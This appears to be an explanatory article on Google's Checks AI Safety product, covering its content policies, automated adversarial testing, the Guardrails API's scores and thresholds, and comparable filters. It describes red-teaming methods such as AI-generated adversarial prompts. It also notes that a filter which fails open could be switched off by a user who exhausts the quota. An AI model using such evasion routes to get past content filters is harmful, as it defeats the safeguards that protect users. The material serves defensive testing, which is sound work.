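# Google Checks AI Safety: testing and filtering for generative AI apps

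## From app privacy scanner to AI safety product

Checks is a compliance product that Google offers to software developers. It has three parts. App Compliance inspects finished mobile apps for privacy problems, Code Compliance looks for the same kind of problem in source code, and Checks AI Safety is for apps that generate text with a language model.

A developer who builds a language model into an app cannot read every reply before release, as they could with the text in an ordinary app, because the model composes each reply in response to whatever the user types. The developer is still responsible for what it writes. A cooking assistant that has answered a thousand questions about cakes may next be asked which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Its developer would like to know beforehand how it will reply or, failing that, to catch a bad reply before the user reads it.

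Google's approach starts from policies, which are named categories of content that an app should not accept or produce, such as harassment. Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, advises makers of generative products to write these policies down. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to "break" an application, as Google describes it, by sending the model prompts chosen to provoke policy violations, so that failures are found before users encounter them. A guardrail is a filter outside the model that inspects its inputs or outputs while the app runs. Guardrails commonly use a classifier, a model that assigns content to categories, usually with a score for each. The guardrail in Checks is a web service called the Guardrails API, which scores text against the policies a developer selects.

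Checks began as a privacy scanner, and its makers have presented AI Safety as an extension of the scanner's method.

### Origins in Google's incubator

The founders of Checks, Fergus Hurley and Nia Castelly, had worked together for years on Google's app store, Google Play. *Introducing Checks* (Castelly and Hurley, 2022) dates the idea to 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect and app developers were telling Google they did not feel ready. They took the idea to Area 120, an in-house incubator where Google employees could work full-time on their own projects. They collected feedback from hundreds of developers over two years, refined the product with 40 early adopters, and launched it in February 2022 with Hurley as general manager and Castelly as legal lead.

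According to ITPro's *Google Checks automates GDPR compliance for mobile app developers*, the first version of Checks had a free tier that covered only the "Data safety" section of a Google Play listing, where developers declare what data their app collects. Checking an app against the GDPR and Californian privacy law cost $249 per month, and Google sold Premium and Enterprise tiers above that.

In May 2023 Google announced that Checks was now "a fully integrated Google product". Li noted in *Google graduates LLM-powered privacy 'Checks' for Android, iOS apps from Area 120* that Area 120 no longer existed by then, and called Checks one of Google's first commercial products to use large language models. Checks was using a language model to inspect other people's apps, but by the end of the year the team was also writing about how to inspect language models themselves. In *Navigating AI Safety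 & Compliance*, Hurley and Rodriguez (2023) advised technology chiefs to test their models with prompts designed to reveal unsafe outputs, to monitor them continuously after release, and to set up a governance framework without waiting for regulators.

The product followed in May 2024, at Google's annual developer conference. In *The power of Checks is now available to all Android and iOS*, Hurley and Castelly (2024) announced that App Compliance was open to every Android and iOS developer, and that Code Compliance and AI Safety were in private preview, available only to approved applicants. They promised that AI Safety "will provide automated adversarial testing", with policies that developers could customise and safety thresholds they could set. They did not mention a filter for running apps, the Guardrails API, which Google's developer documentation describes.

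### Comparing the rules, the promises and the behaviour

According to Hurley and Castelly, the Checks privacy product compares what the rules require of an app, what the developer says the app does, and what it actually does, then reports where these differ. An older Google plan page, *Helping you put privacy first*, calls this "automated triangulation".

The rules come from privacy law and from the app stores. In April 2024, Google's *FAQ* listed regulations in the European Union, the United States and Brazil, along with Google Play's developer policies. By August 2026, Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* had added Canada, China, Korea, South Africa, Japan and India. For Android apps, Google also offers tests against some Play policies, such as whether an app requests only the permissions it needs and whether a children's app follows the store's rules for families.

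Most of what a developer says about data collection is in its privacy policy. Checks uses a language model to turn the policy's legal prose into a list of the data types the developer admits to collecting, so that software can compare the list with other evidence. Checks first read these policies with older natural language processing techniques and later with Gemini, Google's current family of models, according to the notes to an interview with both founders on People of AI (2024), a Google podcast. Between those two stages, VentureBeat reported in May 2023 that Checks was using PaLM, Gemini's predecessor. Checks supports only privacy policies in English.

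Checks gets the other evidence from the app itself, by running automated tests and examining the permissions the app requests, the network traffic it sends, and the software development kits (SDKs) it contains. An SDK is a package of ready-made code from another company, often for advertising or analytics. That company can change what the SDK does without the app's developer noticing.

Suppose a fitness app's privacy policy mentions only email addresses, and an update to an advertising SDK starts sending the phone's precise location to an outside server. The law requires the developer to disclose this. Checks can flag the mismatch between the app's traffic and its policy, even though the developer has not changed any code. Cases like this were a large part of the original pitch. Hurley told VentureBeat that the team had "invested heavily" in understanding SDKs because companies needed to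 see what happened in the whole app, including the parts they had not written.

Google says in its FAQ that Checks does not give legal advice or conclusions. It also says that Checks shares reports only with users of the developer's account, and never with the Google Play team. Without that assurance, a developer might hesitate to give Google a list of possible violations, since Google also decides whether the app can stay in its store.

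Code Compliance inspects apps at an earlier stage. According to Google's *Checks Code Compliance overview*, it uses static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to find where personal data enters a program and how the program then collects, shares or processes it. Google's *How Checks Code Compliance works* reports 93% precision and 84% recall for classifying data types, such as phone numbers. This means that about 93 of every 100 labels the tool assigns are correct, and that it finds about 84 of every 100 items it should. Google does not describe the code it used to measure these figures, so developers cannot tell how well the results would carry over to a different codebase.

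### From data flows to generated text

Hurley and Castelly wrote in 2024 that AI Safety "applies the framework that powers Checks' privacy compliance solution". They did not say what corresponds in AI to each part of the privacy comparison. One plausible reading is that regulations and a company's internal rules set the requirements. The content policies and thresholds that a developer selects would replace the privacy policy as the statement of how the app should behave, and the model's replies to test prompts would replace network traffic.

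The analogy works best for monitoring over time. Many developers use another company's language model, which that company can update much as an advertising firm updates an SDK. The app then behaves differently even though its developer has changed nothing. Hurley and Rodriguez had already advised companies to consider their reliance on other firms' models and to watch for drift in model behaviour. The 2024 announcement included a way to track a model's performance against the chosen policies.

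It is much weaker on what counts as a violation. If a phone sends its location to an advertising server, a tool can record the transmission, and two engineers looking at the same log will agree that it happened. But whether a paragraph about medication is dangerous advice or useful information is a judgement that depends on who is asking, what the app is for and what the developer chooses to allow. Checks has to delegate that judgement to a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. In a September 2024 page on safeguards for generative AI, Google warns developers to expect both false positives, where a classifier marks harmless text as a violation, and harmful text that the classifier misses.

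The errors can also affect some groups more than others, a problem that network logs don't have. Google's example on the same page is its Perspective API, a separate service that scores comments for toxicity. At launch, it gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Comments containing words such as "gay" or "muslim" are more often abusive because those groups attract more abuse online, so a classifier trained on unbalanced data can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

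The privacy product also involves judgement. A language model has to interpret the privacy policy, and it can misread a vague clause. Traffic leaving a phone does not show what the company does with the data afterwards, and an automated test may never reach the screen on which an app misbehaves. Google's older Enterprise plan addressed both of these gaps with optional analysis of a customer's backend systems and a team of human reviewers who tested apps by hand. Still, privacy disputes usually concern a matter of fact. With generated text, the classifier's score is often the only evidence unless a person also reads the text, so the classifier's accuracy matters more for AI Safety than for anything else in Checks. Google's *Guardrails API*, the developer guide to the service, gives no precision and recall figures comparable to those for Code Compliance.

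Developers also have more freedom over content than over privacy, because they must follow privacy law but can choose much of their content policy. A horror fiction app and a homework helper can reasonably set different limits on violence, so adjustable thresholds make sense. However, this also means that a good result in AI Safety shows that an app meets standards its developer chose.

### Who can get access

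Google has described the release stage of AI Safety inconsistently. In its May 2024 announcement, it said the product was in private preview. Four months later, on its page about safeguards, it called the product an "open beta" but in the same sentence asked developers to sign up for access, so only the wording may have changed.

By January 2026, Google had changed its plans considerably from those of 2022. Its pricing page, *Simplify compliance today*, listed a free plan called Essentials that covered an unlimited number of apps, with four reports per app each month. Essentials included privacy regulation monitoring, for which Google had once charged $249 per app. AI Safety was listed as "early access" under the Premium plan, which had a waitlist and no listed price.

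In March 2026, the notes for a Checks plugin in Genkit, Google's toolkit for building AI apps, still listed the Guardrails API as in private preview, with a form for requesting quota. In August, Google's product page, *Simplify AI safety with Checks*, still had a waitlist.

A waitlist on a marketing page is weak evidence by itself, because Google does not always keep these pages current. *Simplify code compliance with AI* still showed a waitlist for Code Compliance in June 2026, but *Getting started with Checks Code Compliance*, part of the developer documentation, shows that the tool was in public preview by August and that developers could run it from the command line. The developer guide to the Guardrails API is therefore a more reliable source, and as of September 2026 it still described the API as an alpha version in private preview. Applicants fill in a form and wait for Google to approve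 a specific Google Cloud project.

Code Compliance has progressed since 2024, but AI Safety has not, as far as the public record shows. Google appears to have announced neither a general release of AI Safety nor its withdrawal. In April 2026, the newest Checks blog entry on Google's *Latest insights* was still the one about the 2024 conference.

Although projects need approval to use it, the Guardrails API probably suits a wider range of software than the rest of Checks. App Compliance supports Android and iOS apps but not web apps. The API's listed prerequisites are an approved project, an enabled service and working authorisation. They don't include a mobile app, which suggests that a website or an internal company tool could also call the API.

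Google's customer claims concern the privacy product. In May 2023, a year before it announced AI Safety, Google said its customers' apps had more than 3 billion combined downloads, a figure that counts installations rather than individual users. It named Miniclip, Rovio, Kongregate, Crayola and Yousician among those customers. It also announced a partnership with the privacy certification programme of the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates video games in the United States. Google's App Compliance page, *Simplify app compliance with AI*, displays the logos of Mattel, Headspace, Mercado Libre and Sesame Workshop, among others. Neither the download figure nor the logos show how many developers use AI Safety, and Google's product page for AI Safety names no customers.

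## Content policies and adversarial testing before release

Google markets Checks AI Safety as a way to align an AI product with "custom policies and regulations". Alignment here means that an app's behaviour matches a chosen set of rules, which is narrower than the usual meaning in AI research, where it refers to giving a system goals or values that people would endorse. A chatbot that never swears complies with a ban on profanity, whatever else it does, and a developer can test for that without knowing anything about the model's values. The value of such testing therefore depends largely on which rules Checks offers.

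### The eight documented policies

In its guide to the Guardrails API, Google lists eight policies and gives each a one-sentence definition.

| Policy | Content it covers |
|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Facilitates, promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities |
| Soliciting and reciting personal data | Asks for or reveals someone's sensitive personal information |
| Harassment | Malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive towards another person |
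| Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit in nature |
| Hate speech | "Generally accepted as being hate speech" |
| Medical information | Facilitates, promotes or enables access to harmful medical advice |
| Violence and gore | Gratuitous descriptions of realistic violence or gore |
| Obscenity and profanity | Vulgar, profane or offensive language |

The definitions are so short that they leave many cases open. The one for hate speech is circular. *Method*, Google's technical reference for the API, better defines it as promoting violence, hatred or discrimination on the basis of race, religion "etc." But the maker of a history app could not tell from either definition whether its chatbot may quote a Nazi speech to explain it. The personal data policy covers asking for information as well as revealing it, so a banking assistant might violate it by requesting an account number it needs.

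The medical policy seems to have become narrower. The Go Authors' *policy checker* (2024), a piece of code by the maintainers of Google's programming language Go, contains an earlier wording copied from the Checks policy list. That wording covers a model that provides medical advice or guidance of any kind, while Google's current documents cover only harmful advice. Under the old wording, an app that told people to take a tablet with food would have broken the policy. Google does not explain whether it also retrained the classifier when it changed the definition.

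It is also unclear whether developers can add policies beyond these eight. According to the technical documents, each API request must name its policies from the fixed list, and Google documents no field for describing a new one. Developers can choose which of the eight to apply and set a threshold for each, and the 2024 announcement described customisation in much the same terms. However, Google's product page offers "custom-defined safeguards" alongside "off-the-shelf content safety policies", which suggests that customers can write their own rules.

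Adjusting a threshold is a poor substitute for writing a new rule. For example, a company that makes homework software might want its chatbot to avoid the subject of alcohol. It could lower the threshold for dangerous content, but that would make the filter stricter about everything in the category, including chemistry questions, and might still let through a harmless remark about wine. The public documentation describes only a choice among eight policies, though Google may offer custom rules privately to approved customers or may still be building them.

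### What the policies miss: the Air Canada chatbot

None of the eight policies covers the kind of failure in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that Hurley has cited. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied to a question about bereavement fares that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded applications made after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within a week. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

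Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

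The ruling has less legal weight than its fame suggests because it is not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out. It is also uncertain whether the case involved generative AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves the question open.

The chatbot's answer would pass all eight policies. It was polite, revealed nothing private, and had nothing to do with violence, sex or medicine. A content classifier that let it through would be working correctly. To catch the mistake, Air Canada would have had to compare the answer with its own fare rules on the linked page. Conversely, an accurate list of cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed may well break the dangerous content policy. A company that has to get its refund terms right therefore needs a separate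 test that checks answers against the current terms.

### How the testing works

Google has described the automated testing only in outline. The fullest public account is one sentence in Genkit's plugin notes. The developer configures policies as in the Guardrails API, Checks creates adversarial prompts and tests the model with them, and a report identifies the prompts and policies that "may need further investigation". According to Hurley and Castelly, developers can run the tests on the AI models they prefer. Google does not appear to have published how many prompts Checks sends, in which languages, or whether it tests long conversations as well as single questions. Google's general guide to adversarial testing describes what each step usually involves, though Checks may work differently.

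The developer first chooses the policies and thresholds. It is best to set the thresholds before seeing any results, because raising one after a bad report will improve the report even if the app hasn't changed.

Google distinguishes explicitly adversarial test prompts, which contain policy-violating language or try to trick the model, from implicitly adversarial ones, which look innocent but touch on something sensitive. Google's example of an explicit prompt is "how to build a bomb". For the cooking assistant, an implicit one might ask which two cleaning products would remove burnt fat fastest when combined. Implicit prompts matter because existing safety features tend to catch openly toxic language, so a test containing only such language would be too easy. Google also recommends varying the length, vocabulary and phrasing of the prompts, covering many topics under each policy, and including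 unusual uses of the product. A team can write a few dozen examples per category by hand and then expand the set with software.

Google suggests using safety classifiers to judge most of the replies, but warns that their accuracy may be low for "loosely-defined constructs" such as hate speech, which is one of the eight Checks policies. For these categories, it says human raters are critical for checking the labels the classifier is uncertain about. Human labels are also imperfect, since raters with different backgrounds can label the same text differently.

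Google's own teams gradually moved towards combining automatic and human ratings. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) describes how Google Research's internal testing at first relied entirely on human ratings. These were slow, and they were inconsistent because the raters had no standard definitions of safety. Google Research then wrote guidelines tied to specific policies and began using language models as automatic raters, with experts taking the complex or ambiguous cases. Google has not disclosed whether Checks sends any replies to human reviewers.

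The last step is a report that gives the failure rate for each policy and examples of the worst replies. The developer can then train the model further or add filters, and run the tests again. An update from the model's supplier is another reason to repeat them. Reusing the same prompts lets the developer compare results from month to month, but the developer may end up fixing only the failures those prompts reveal. New prompts reduce that risk, but a higher failure rate may then reflect harder prompts rather than a worse app.

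### Generating the prompts with a language model

Writing thousands of adversarial prompts by hand is slow and exposes the writers to a lot of unpleasant material. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to have a language model write most of the prompts. AART stands for AI-Assisted Red-Teaming, and red teaming is another term for adversarial testing. No public source seems to show whether Checks uses AART, a descendant of it or something unrelated. The paper is still a useful, detailed example of the technique from inside Google, from around the time the Checks team was turning to AI safety.

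Simply asking a model for harmful questions tends to produce a narrow set. AART instead breaks the request into parts:

1. The developer asks a model for lists of things to vary, such as types of crime, formats of writing and regions of the world.
2. People remove irrelevant entries from the lists and decide how many prompts they want of each kind.
3. The model combines entries into prompts, for example a request for a social media post on how to graffiti the statue of David in Florence. It also has to explain why each prompt is harmful and how it fits the region and format.
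4. The developer uses the labels attached to each prompt to check what the set covers.

In a demonstration, the researchers imagined an English-language writing app with users worldwide, whose developer was most worried about dangerous and illegal activities. They used PaLM to generate 3,269 prompts, then read a sample of 120 and judged 92.5% to be good quality and useful for testing. Nearly all the sampled prompts referred to the intended crime and region, but only 85% sensibly used one of the intended formats.

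The AART paper also compares its prompts with existing sets by counting keywords. Every 100 AART prompts contained about 38 mentions of the listed crimes and 41 of the listed regions. A simpler automated method, adapted from earlier work, produced 21 mentions of the crimes and none of the regions, and a large collection of human-written attacks from Anthropic had about 3 and 2. This is good evidence that prompts written for one app may be a poor test of another. It is weaker evidence that AART beats human testers, because the people who wrote the older prompts had different instructions and no reason to mention those regions. The counts also don't measure how often the prompts make a model fail.

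AART's coverage was uneven even on the measure that favoured it. Five place names, including Micronesia, made up 53.4% of all mentions of regions, and 13 writing formats appeared in only one prompt each. When asked for the most dangerous and harmful crimes, the model also listed circuses, horse racing and landfills. The researchers left the lists unedited to show the range of output, but they say human review is critical in real use. They also warn that the method can miss new forms of attack, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training.

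Better models have probably made some of these errors rarer since 2023, but Google's *ai responsibility update 2026* (2026) still describes pairing automated adversarial testing with human experts who provide "critical oversight".

### What a clean result shows

A developer who runs 300 adversarial prompts and gets no violations can be 95% confident that the app fails on no more than about 1% of such prompts, but can't conclude that it never fails. If the model failed on 1% of them, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and the chance would be even lower at higher failure rates. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

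Even with a limit of 1%, an app that receives 10,000 prompts of this kind could still give 100 bad replies.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and representative of the kind of prompt being tested. Machine-generated prompts can easily break the independence assumption. If 20 of the 300 are slight variations on one question about credit card fraud, the model will probably pass or fail most of them together, so they provide much less information than 20 separate questions would.

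Google advises building adversarial tests from inputs chosen to cause trouble rather than from a sample of normal use. The 1% figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday users, whose questions are mostly easier. It also does not cover a determined attacker who studies each refusal and tries again with new wording.

The results also depend on the judge, because the developer sees only the violations it detects. If a classifier catches four out of five violations, regardless of type, the upper limit on the violation rate rises only from 1% to 1.25%. But classifiers rarely miss violations at random. One that fails to recognise insults in coded slang will pass nearly every reply that contains them, and running ten times as many prompts will not reveal the problem.

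If one classifier both grades the tests and filters the live app, a reply in coded slang that it misses would pass the test before release and later reach a user. Google has not documented whether the Checks testing product uses the Guardrails classifier to grade replies. The Genkit plugin does allow this, because its live filter and its offline evaluator, which scores test replies that the developer supplies, both call the Guardrails API. Using the same classifier shows the developer in advance which test replies the filter would block, but the filter then provides no independent check on what the tests missed.

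A second classifier from another supplier would help, as long as it did not share the weakness. Human review helps too, but reviewers need to read a random sample of the replies that passed as well as those with borderline scores. Otherwise, they will never see a harmful reply that the classifier scored as clearly safe.

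## The Guardrails API: scoring and blocking text while the app runs

The Guardrails API takes a piece of text and returns a score and a verdict for each policy. The developer decides, in their own code, whether to show the text, replace it or just record the result.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant how to bake a cake, and the model answers "Mix, bake, cool, frost, and enjoy" (the text in Google's examples). Before showing the answer, the app sends it to Checks with a list of policies. The API requires only the text and the policies, according to Google's reference. The text can be a user's message or a model's reply, but the API does not accept images or sound.

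The developer can also give the language as a two-letter code, such as "en". If the code is missing or invalid, the system tries to detect the language.

Another optional field holds the prompt that produced the reply. Some replies, such as "Yes, but only half a tablet", are impossible to judge without the question. The API has no separate field for earlier messages, so in a long conversation the developer must decide how much of the history to include.

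Each policy can have its own threshold, which is 0.5 unless the developer sets another. The developer can also choose between a "stable" and a "latest" version of the classifier. Google uses the latest version by default, so scores could shift after an update, and the same threshold might then block more text. The stable version presumably changes less often, though Google does not give an update schedule for either.

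The response contains a score and a verdict for each policy. Text violates a policy if its score is at or above the threshold, and passes if it is below. The API can also return a classification error, which means it could not reach a verdict. The API does not give reasons or mark the offending sentence, so if it flags a 600-word reply for harassment, the developer has to find the cause by reading the reply or resubmitting parts of it.

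### Moving the threshold

Google's developer guide includes a sample response with scores for all eight policies. The verdicts in the table come from applying three different thresholds to those scores.

| Policy | Sample score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.964 | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| Obscenity and profanity | 0.876 | Violates | Violates | Violates |
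| Dangerous content | 0.764 | Violates | Violates | Passes |
| Hate speech | 0.45 | Violates | Passes | Passes |
| Harassment | 0.430 | Violates | Passes | Passes |
| Sexually explicit | 0.197 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Medical information | 0.05 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Soliciting and reciting personal data | 0.0009 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The sample response shows the format, not measured scores. Google prints it below a request about the cake recipe, but that request lists only two policies and the response covers eight. The response also includes a score of 0.964 for violence and gore, which would be implausible for a cake recipe.

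Blueinfy's *Guardrails for AI Applications* (2026), an outside write-up of Google's tools, describes the score as a likelihood. A score of 0.764 can be taken as an exact 76.4% chance that the text violates the policy only if about 76 of every 100 texts with this score are violations, and Google does not appear to have published a test of this. Scores for different policies may not be comparable either. A high score also does not mean that the text is especially harmful, since a mild but unmistakable insult might score higher for harassment than a veiled threat.

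Developers therefore need to choose thresholds using examples from their own app. They could collect the scores for a few thousand real messages, have people label a sample, and count how many violations and harmless messages fall on each side of a possible threshold. Because the API returns the score as well as the verdict, they can try many thresholds on the stored scores without calling it again. They can also use two thresholds, for example blocking messages that score 0.9 or more and sending those that score between 0.6 and 0.9 to a reviewer.

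### Why most blocked messages may be harmless

A filter can classify nearly all messages correctly even if most of the messages it blocks are acceptable. Suppose an app handles 1,000,000 messages, 0.1% of which violate a policy, and its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the app blocks every flagged message, it will block 950 violations and 19,980 acceptable messages. These rates are hypothetical because Google does not publish the real ones.

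- Of the 1,000 violations, the filter blocks 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless messages, it blocks 19,980.

The filter blocks 20,930 messages, of which only 950, or about 4.5%, are real violations. Most are false positives because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

Raising the threshold will usually reduce false positives, but the filter will miss more violations. If a higher threshold lowered the false positive rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 80%, the filter would correctly block 800 messages and wrongly block 1,998. About 29% of the blocked messages would then be real violations, but 200 violations would get through instead of 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on which would do more harm in the app, a missed violation or a needless refusal.

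The same arithmetic can make a filter look better in testing than it will in use. If half the replies in an adversarial test set violate the policy, and a filter catches 95% of violations and flags 2% of harmless text, about 98% of the replies it blocks will be violations. With the same error rates, that share will be lower in ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer.

Each additional policy adds false positives. If each of the eight policies wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless messages would fail at least one. Real errors probably overlap, so the total would be lower. Even so, a developer has good reason to leave out policies the app doesn't need.

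### Logging and blocking

The most cautious way to start is to log violations without changing what the user sees. Google's guide suggests this for monitoring and auditing. Before turning on blocking, developers can also use the logs to find out how often a threshold would block harmless text.

However, Google's sample logging code records too little for that purpose. When it finds a violation, it records the policy, score and verdict, but not the text. A reviewer would see that something scored 0.7 for harassment without being able to check whether it was harassment. The code also records nothing about text that passes, so a reviewer couldn't use the log to find missed violations. A developer would have to store at least a sample of all the text, which creates a privacy problem because people tell chatbots personal things.

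In Google's blocking sample, the app checks the user's message first. If the message violates a policy, the app replies "Sorry, I can't help you with this request" and never calls the model. Otherwise it calls the model and checks the reply, with the user's message as context. If the reply violates a policy, the app sends the same refusal. The sample sets a threshold of 0.6 for dangerous content and uses the default for hate speech.

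Checking the model's reply matters because an innocent question can lead to a harmful answer. Checking the user's message avoids a model call when the request is plainly unacceptable, but it can also turn away people who need help. For example, someone who pastes in an abusive message from a colleague and asks how to respond may trigger the harassment policy. An app that checked only the reply could still help them, as long as the reply didn't repeat the abuse.

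### Checking a reply as it streams

Many chatbots display a reply as the model generates it. If the app waits for the complete reply before checking it, the user sees nothing in the meantime. Google suggests sending the text to the API while the model is still generating it, to reduce the delay the user notices.

Google's streaming samples wait until the third chunk of text arrives. From then on, they send the API everything the model has written so far each time a new chunk arrives. This gives the classifier as much context as possible, but it also means that the API reads the beginning of the reply again and again. Take a reply of 100 chunks, each with 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The app makes 98 calls, and the API reads

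20 × (3 + 4 + … + 100) = 100,940 tokens.

A single check at the end would read 2,000 tokens. Checking after every tenth chunk would take 10 calls and read 11,000 tokens, but up to 200 tokens could reach the screen between checks.

Early checks are also less reliable. Google warns that incomplete context can cause false positives and advises developers to gather enough text before calling the API. For example, a reply describing how two cleaning products react may look dangerous until the next sentence warns against mixing them. If the app stops a reply at the first violation, each extra check increases the chance of stopping a harmless one.

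The user may also read something harmful in a streamed reply before the app has checked it. Google's streaming samples only log violations, leaving developers to write the code that stops a reply or removes text from the screen. A developer could hold back each chunk until it passes, but this would bring back some of the delay that streaming is meant to avoid.

### When the check fails

Sometimes the API returns no result because of a network fault, an outage at Google or an exhausted quota. The app can then fail open (show the unchecked text) or fail closed (withhold it).

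Google's blocking sample in the Go programming language fails open. If the API call fails, the program continues as though the text had passed, and it does not record the error. During an outage the app would run without a filter, and its developer might never find out. The Python version has no error handling, so a failed call would crash the program before it displayed a reply, which in effect means it fails closed. Google does not explain the difference, and it may well be accidental.

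Both versions also let text through when the API returns a classification error as its verdict, because they check only for a violation verdict. Developers who want to block text whenever a check fails need to handle classification errors as well as failed calls.

The right choice depends on the app. Suppose the API is unavailable for 10,000 of the million messages in the earlier example, and about 10 of those violate a policy. Failing open lets all 10 through, while failing closed blocks them but also withholds about 9,990 harmless messages. For a recipe app, letting 10 bad messages through may be acceptable if it keeps the app available, but an app for children might be better off showing an apology until the service returns.

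Failing open is riskier if users can cause the failure. Someone who sent enough messages to exhaust the app's quota might be able to turn off the filter and then ask for whatever they wanted. Limiting how many messages each user can send would make this harder. The developer could also retry a failed call, then fall back on a simpler filter that runs on the app's own server.

Other suppliers differ on what happens when a check can't be completed. By default, TrueFoundry's *OPA Guardrails* enforces its rules but ignores errors, while ByteChef, an automation platform, blocks every request it can't check and has no option to let such requests through.

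### The Genkit plugin

Most of the public evidence that anyone uses the API comes from two Google projects. One is Genkit, an open-source framework for AI apps. *Announcing Genkit Middleware* (Gill, 2026) describes middleware as hooks that intercept calls to a model and add custom behaviour. The Checks plugin works this way. A developer lists the policies and thresholds in the code that calls the model. The plugin sends inputs and outputs to the Guardrails API and blocks those that fail, so the developer doesn't have to write the blocking code.

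The plugin's documentation, Genkit's *Checks*, illustrates thresholds with two extreme settings. A threshold of 0.01 for violence and gore blocks anything even slightly violent, while one of 0.99 for dangerous content blocks almost nothing. The documentation does not explain what happens when an API call fails, so a developer would need to test this before relying on the plugin.

The existence of a plugin doesn't show that many people use it, and its documentation names no users.

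### Oscar, the Go team's experiment

The other project, Oscar, shows in much more detail how a team used the API. The Go project's *Oscar, an open-source contributor agent architecture* describes Oscar as an experiment in automating the dull parts of software maintenance, such as connecting new bug reports with old ones. Its prototype, Gaby, uses Gemini and replies to new reports about the Go language with up to ten related links.

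On 18 December 2024, contributor tatianab (2024) proposed adding the API to Oscar in *set up Guardrails API to check LLM inputs/outputs*. The team added the code two days later. The code checks overviews, which a language model generates from documents, against all eight policies. An option called "enforcepolicy", off by default, turns on the checks and shows the results on the overview page of Oscar's web interface. The team had not yet published any overviews elsewhere, so only people using that interface, presumably staff, would have seen them.

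Despite the option's name, Oscar's code seems to label violations without blocking them. In one test, the Go project (2024) replaced the API with a dummy checker that flags any text containing the word "bad". Oscar still returned the overview, with the violation attached. The test also shows that Oscar checks each source document and the instructions separately, then checks the finished overview with all of them as context, so an overview of two documents takes four API calls.

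Oscar stores the results so that it doesn't have to check the same text twice. If a call fails, Oscar records an error but does not count it as a violation or store it as a result, so it can try again later. This is better than Google's Go sample because the error is at least recorded. Oscar handles classification errors less well. They arrive inside a successful response, so Oscar would store them like any other result, and it does not count them as violations. If someone requested the same overview again, Oscar would reuse the stored error instead of asking the API for a verdict.

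The team also saved some real API responses for tests. One test checks that Oscar recognises a violation by sending the message "tell me John Smith's SSN please", a request for someone's US social security number. In the response from 6 January 2025, which the Go project published with its code, the message scored 0.895 for soliciting and reciting personal data, well above the default threshold. Another test requires the phrase "some benign text" to pass all eight policies.

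These are easy cases, so they provide little evidence of accuracy on harder ones. The tests normally replay the saved responses, so they would still pass if Google's classifier later got worse. The saved response includes a time of 560 milliseconds reported by Google's server, a rare indication of speed. At that rate, checking a message and then the reply would add about 1.1 seconds, although one call is far too few to estimate typical performance.

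It is unclear whether the Go team ever used the checks regularly. In July 2026, the five most recent changes to Oscar were all automatic updates to the outside code it depends on.

No company outside Google appears to have said publicly that it uses the Guardrails API or any other part of Checks AI Safety. Blueinfy explains how the API works but does not name a user. Some companies may use it without saying so, since those in a private preview have little reason to announce it and often don't discuss their safety filters.

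## How Checks compares with other guardrail tools

A developer waiting for access to the Guardrails API can use other tools to filter an app. Google offers four other products that check a language model's inputs, outputs, or attempted actions, and several other companies offer their own.

Some of these products also guard agents, which are models that can act through software tools, for example by sending an email. Each request to use a tool is called a tool call. Agents increase the danger of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or incoming email.

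| Tool | Form | What it checks | Rules | Result | Prompt injection | Access and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks Guardrails API | Hosted | Text to and from any model | Eight preset policies | Score and verdict | No policy for it | Private preview, no listed price |
| Gemini safety filters | Hosted | Gemini's replies | Four adjustable categories | Block, with scores | No separate check | Part of the Gemini API on Google Cloud |
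| Model Armor | Hosted | Text, documents and images | Preset categories and custom topics | Log or block | Yes | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million |
| ShieldGemma | Download | Text, or images with version 2 | Six policies, which developers can change by retraining | Yes or no, with a probability | No separate check | Open weights |
| Semantic governance policies | Hosted | An agent's proposed tool calls | Plain-language rules and the user's request | Block | Blocks actions that result from it | Preview |
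| Amazon Bedrock's InvokeGuardrailChecks | Hosted | Prompts, replies and tool results | Preset checks | Score | Yes | Seven AWS regions |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Software library | Text, through other models | Depends on the models | Block | Depends on the models | Open source |

All seven are filters. The part of Checks that writes adversarial prompts has no counterpart among them.

### Google's other text filters

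An app built on Gemini already has access to filters. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists four categories that developers can adjust: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Each reply gets two scores per category, one for how likely it is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. In Google's sample output, a reply scores 0.954 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.434 for its severity. The Guardrails API returns a single score per policy, so it can't show likelihood and severity separately.

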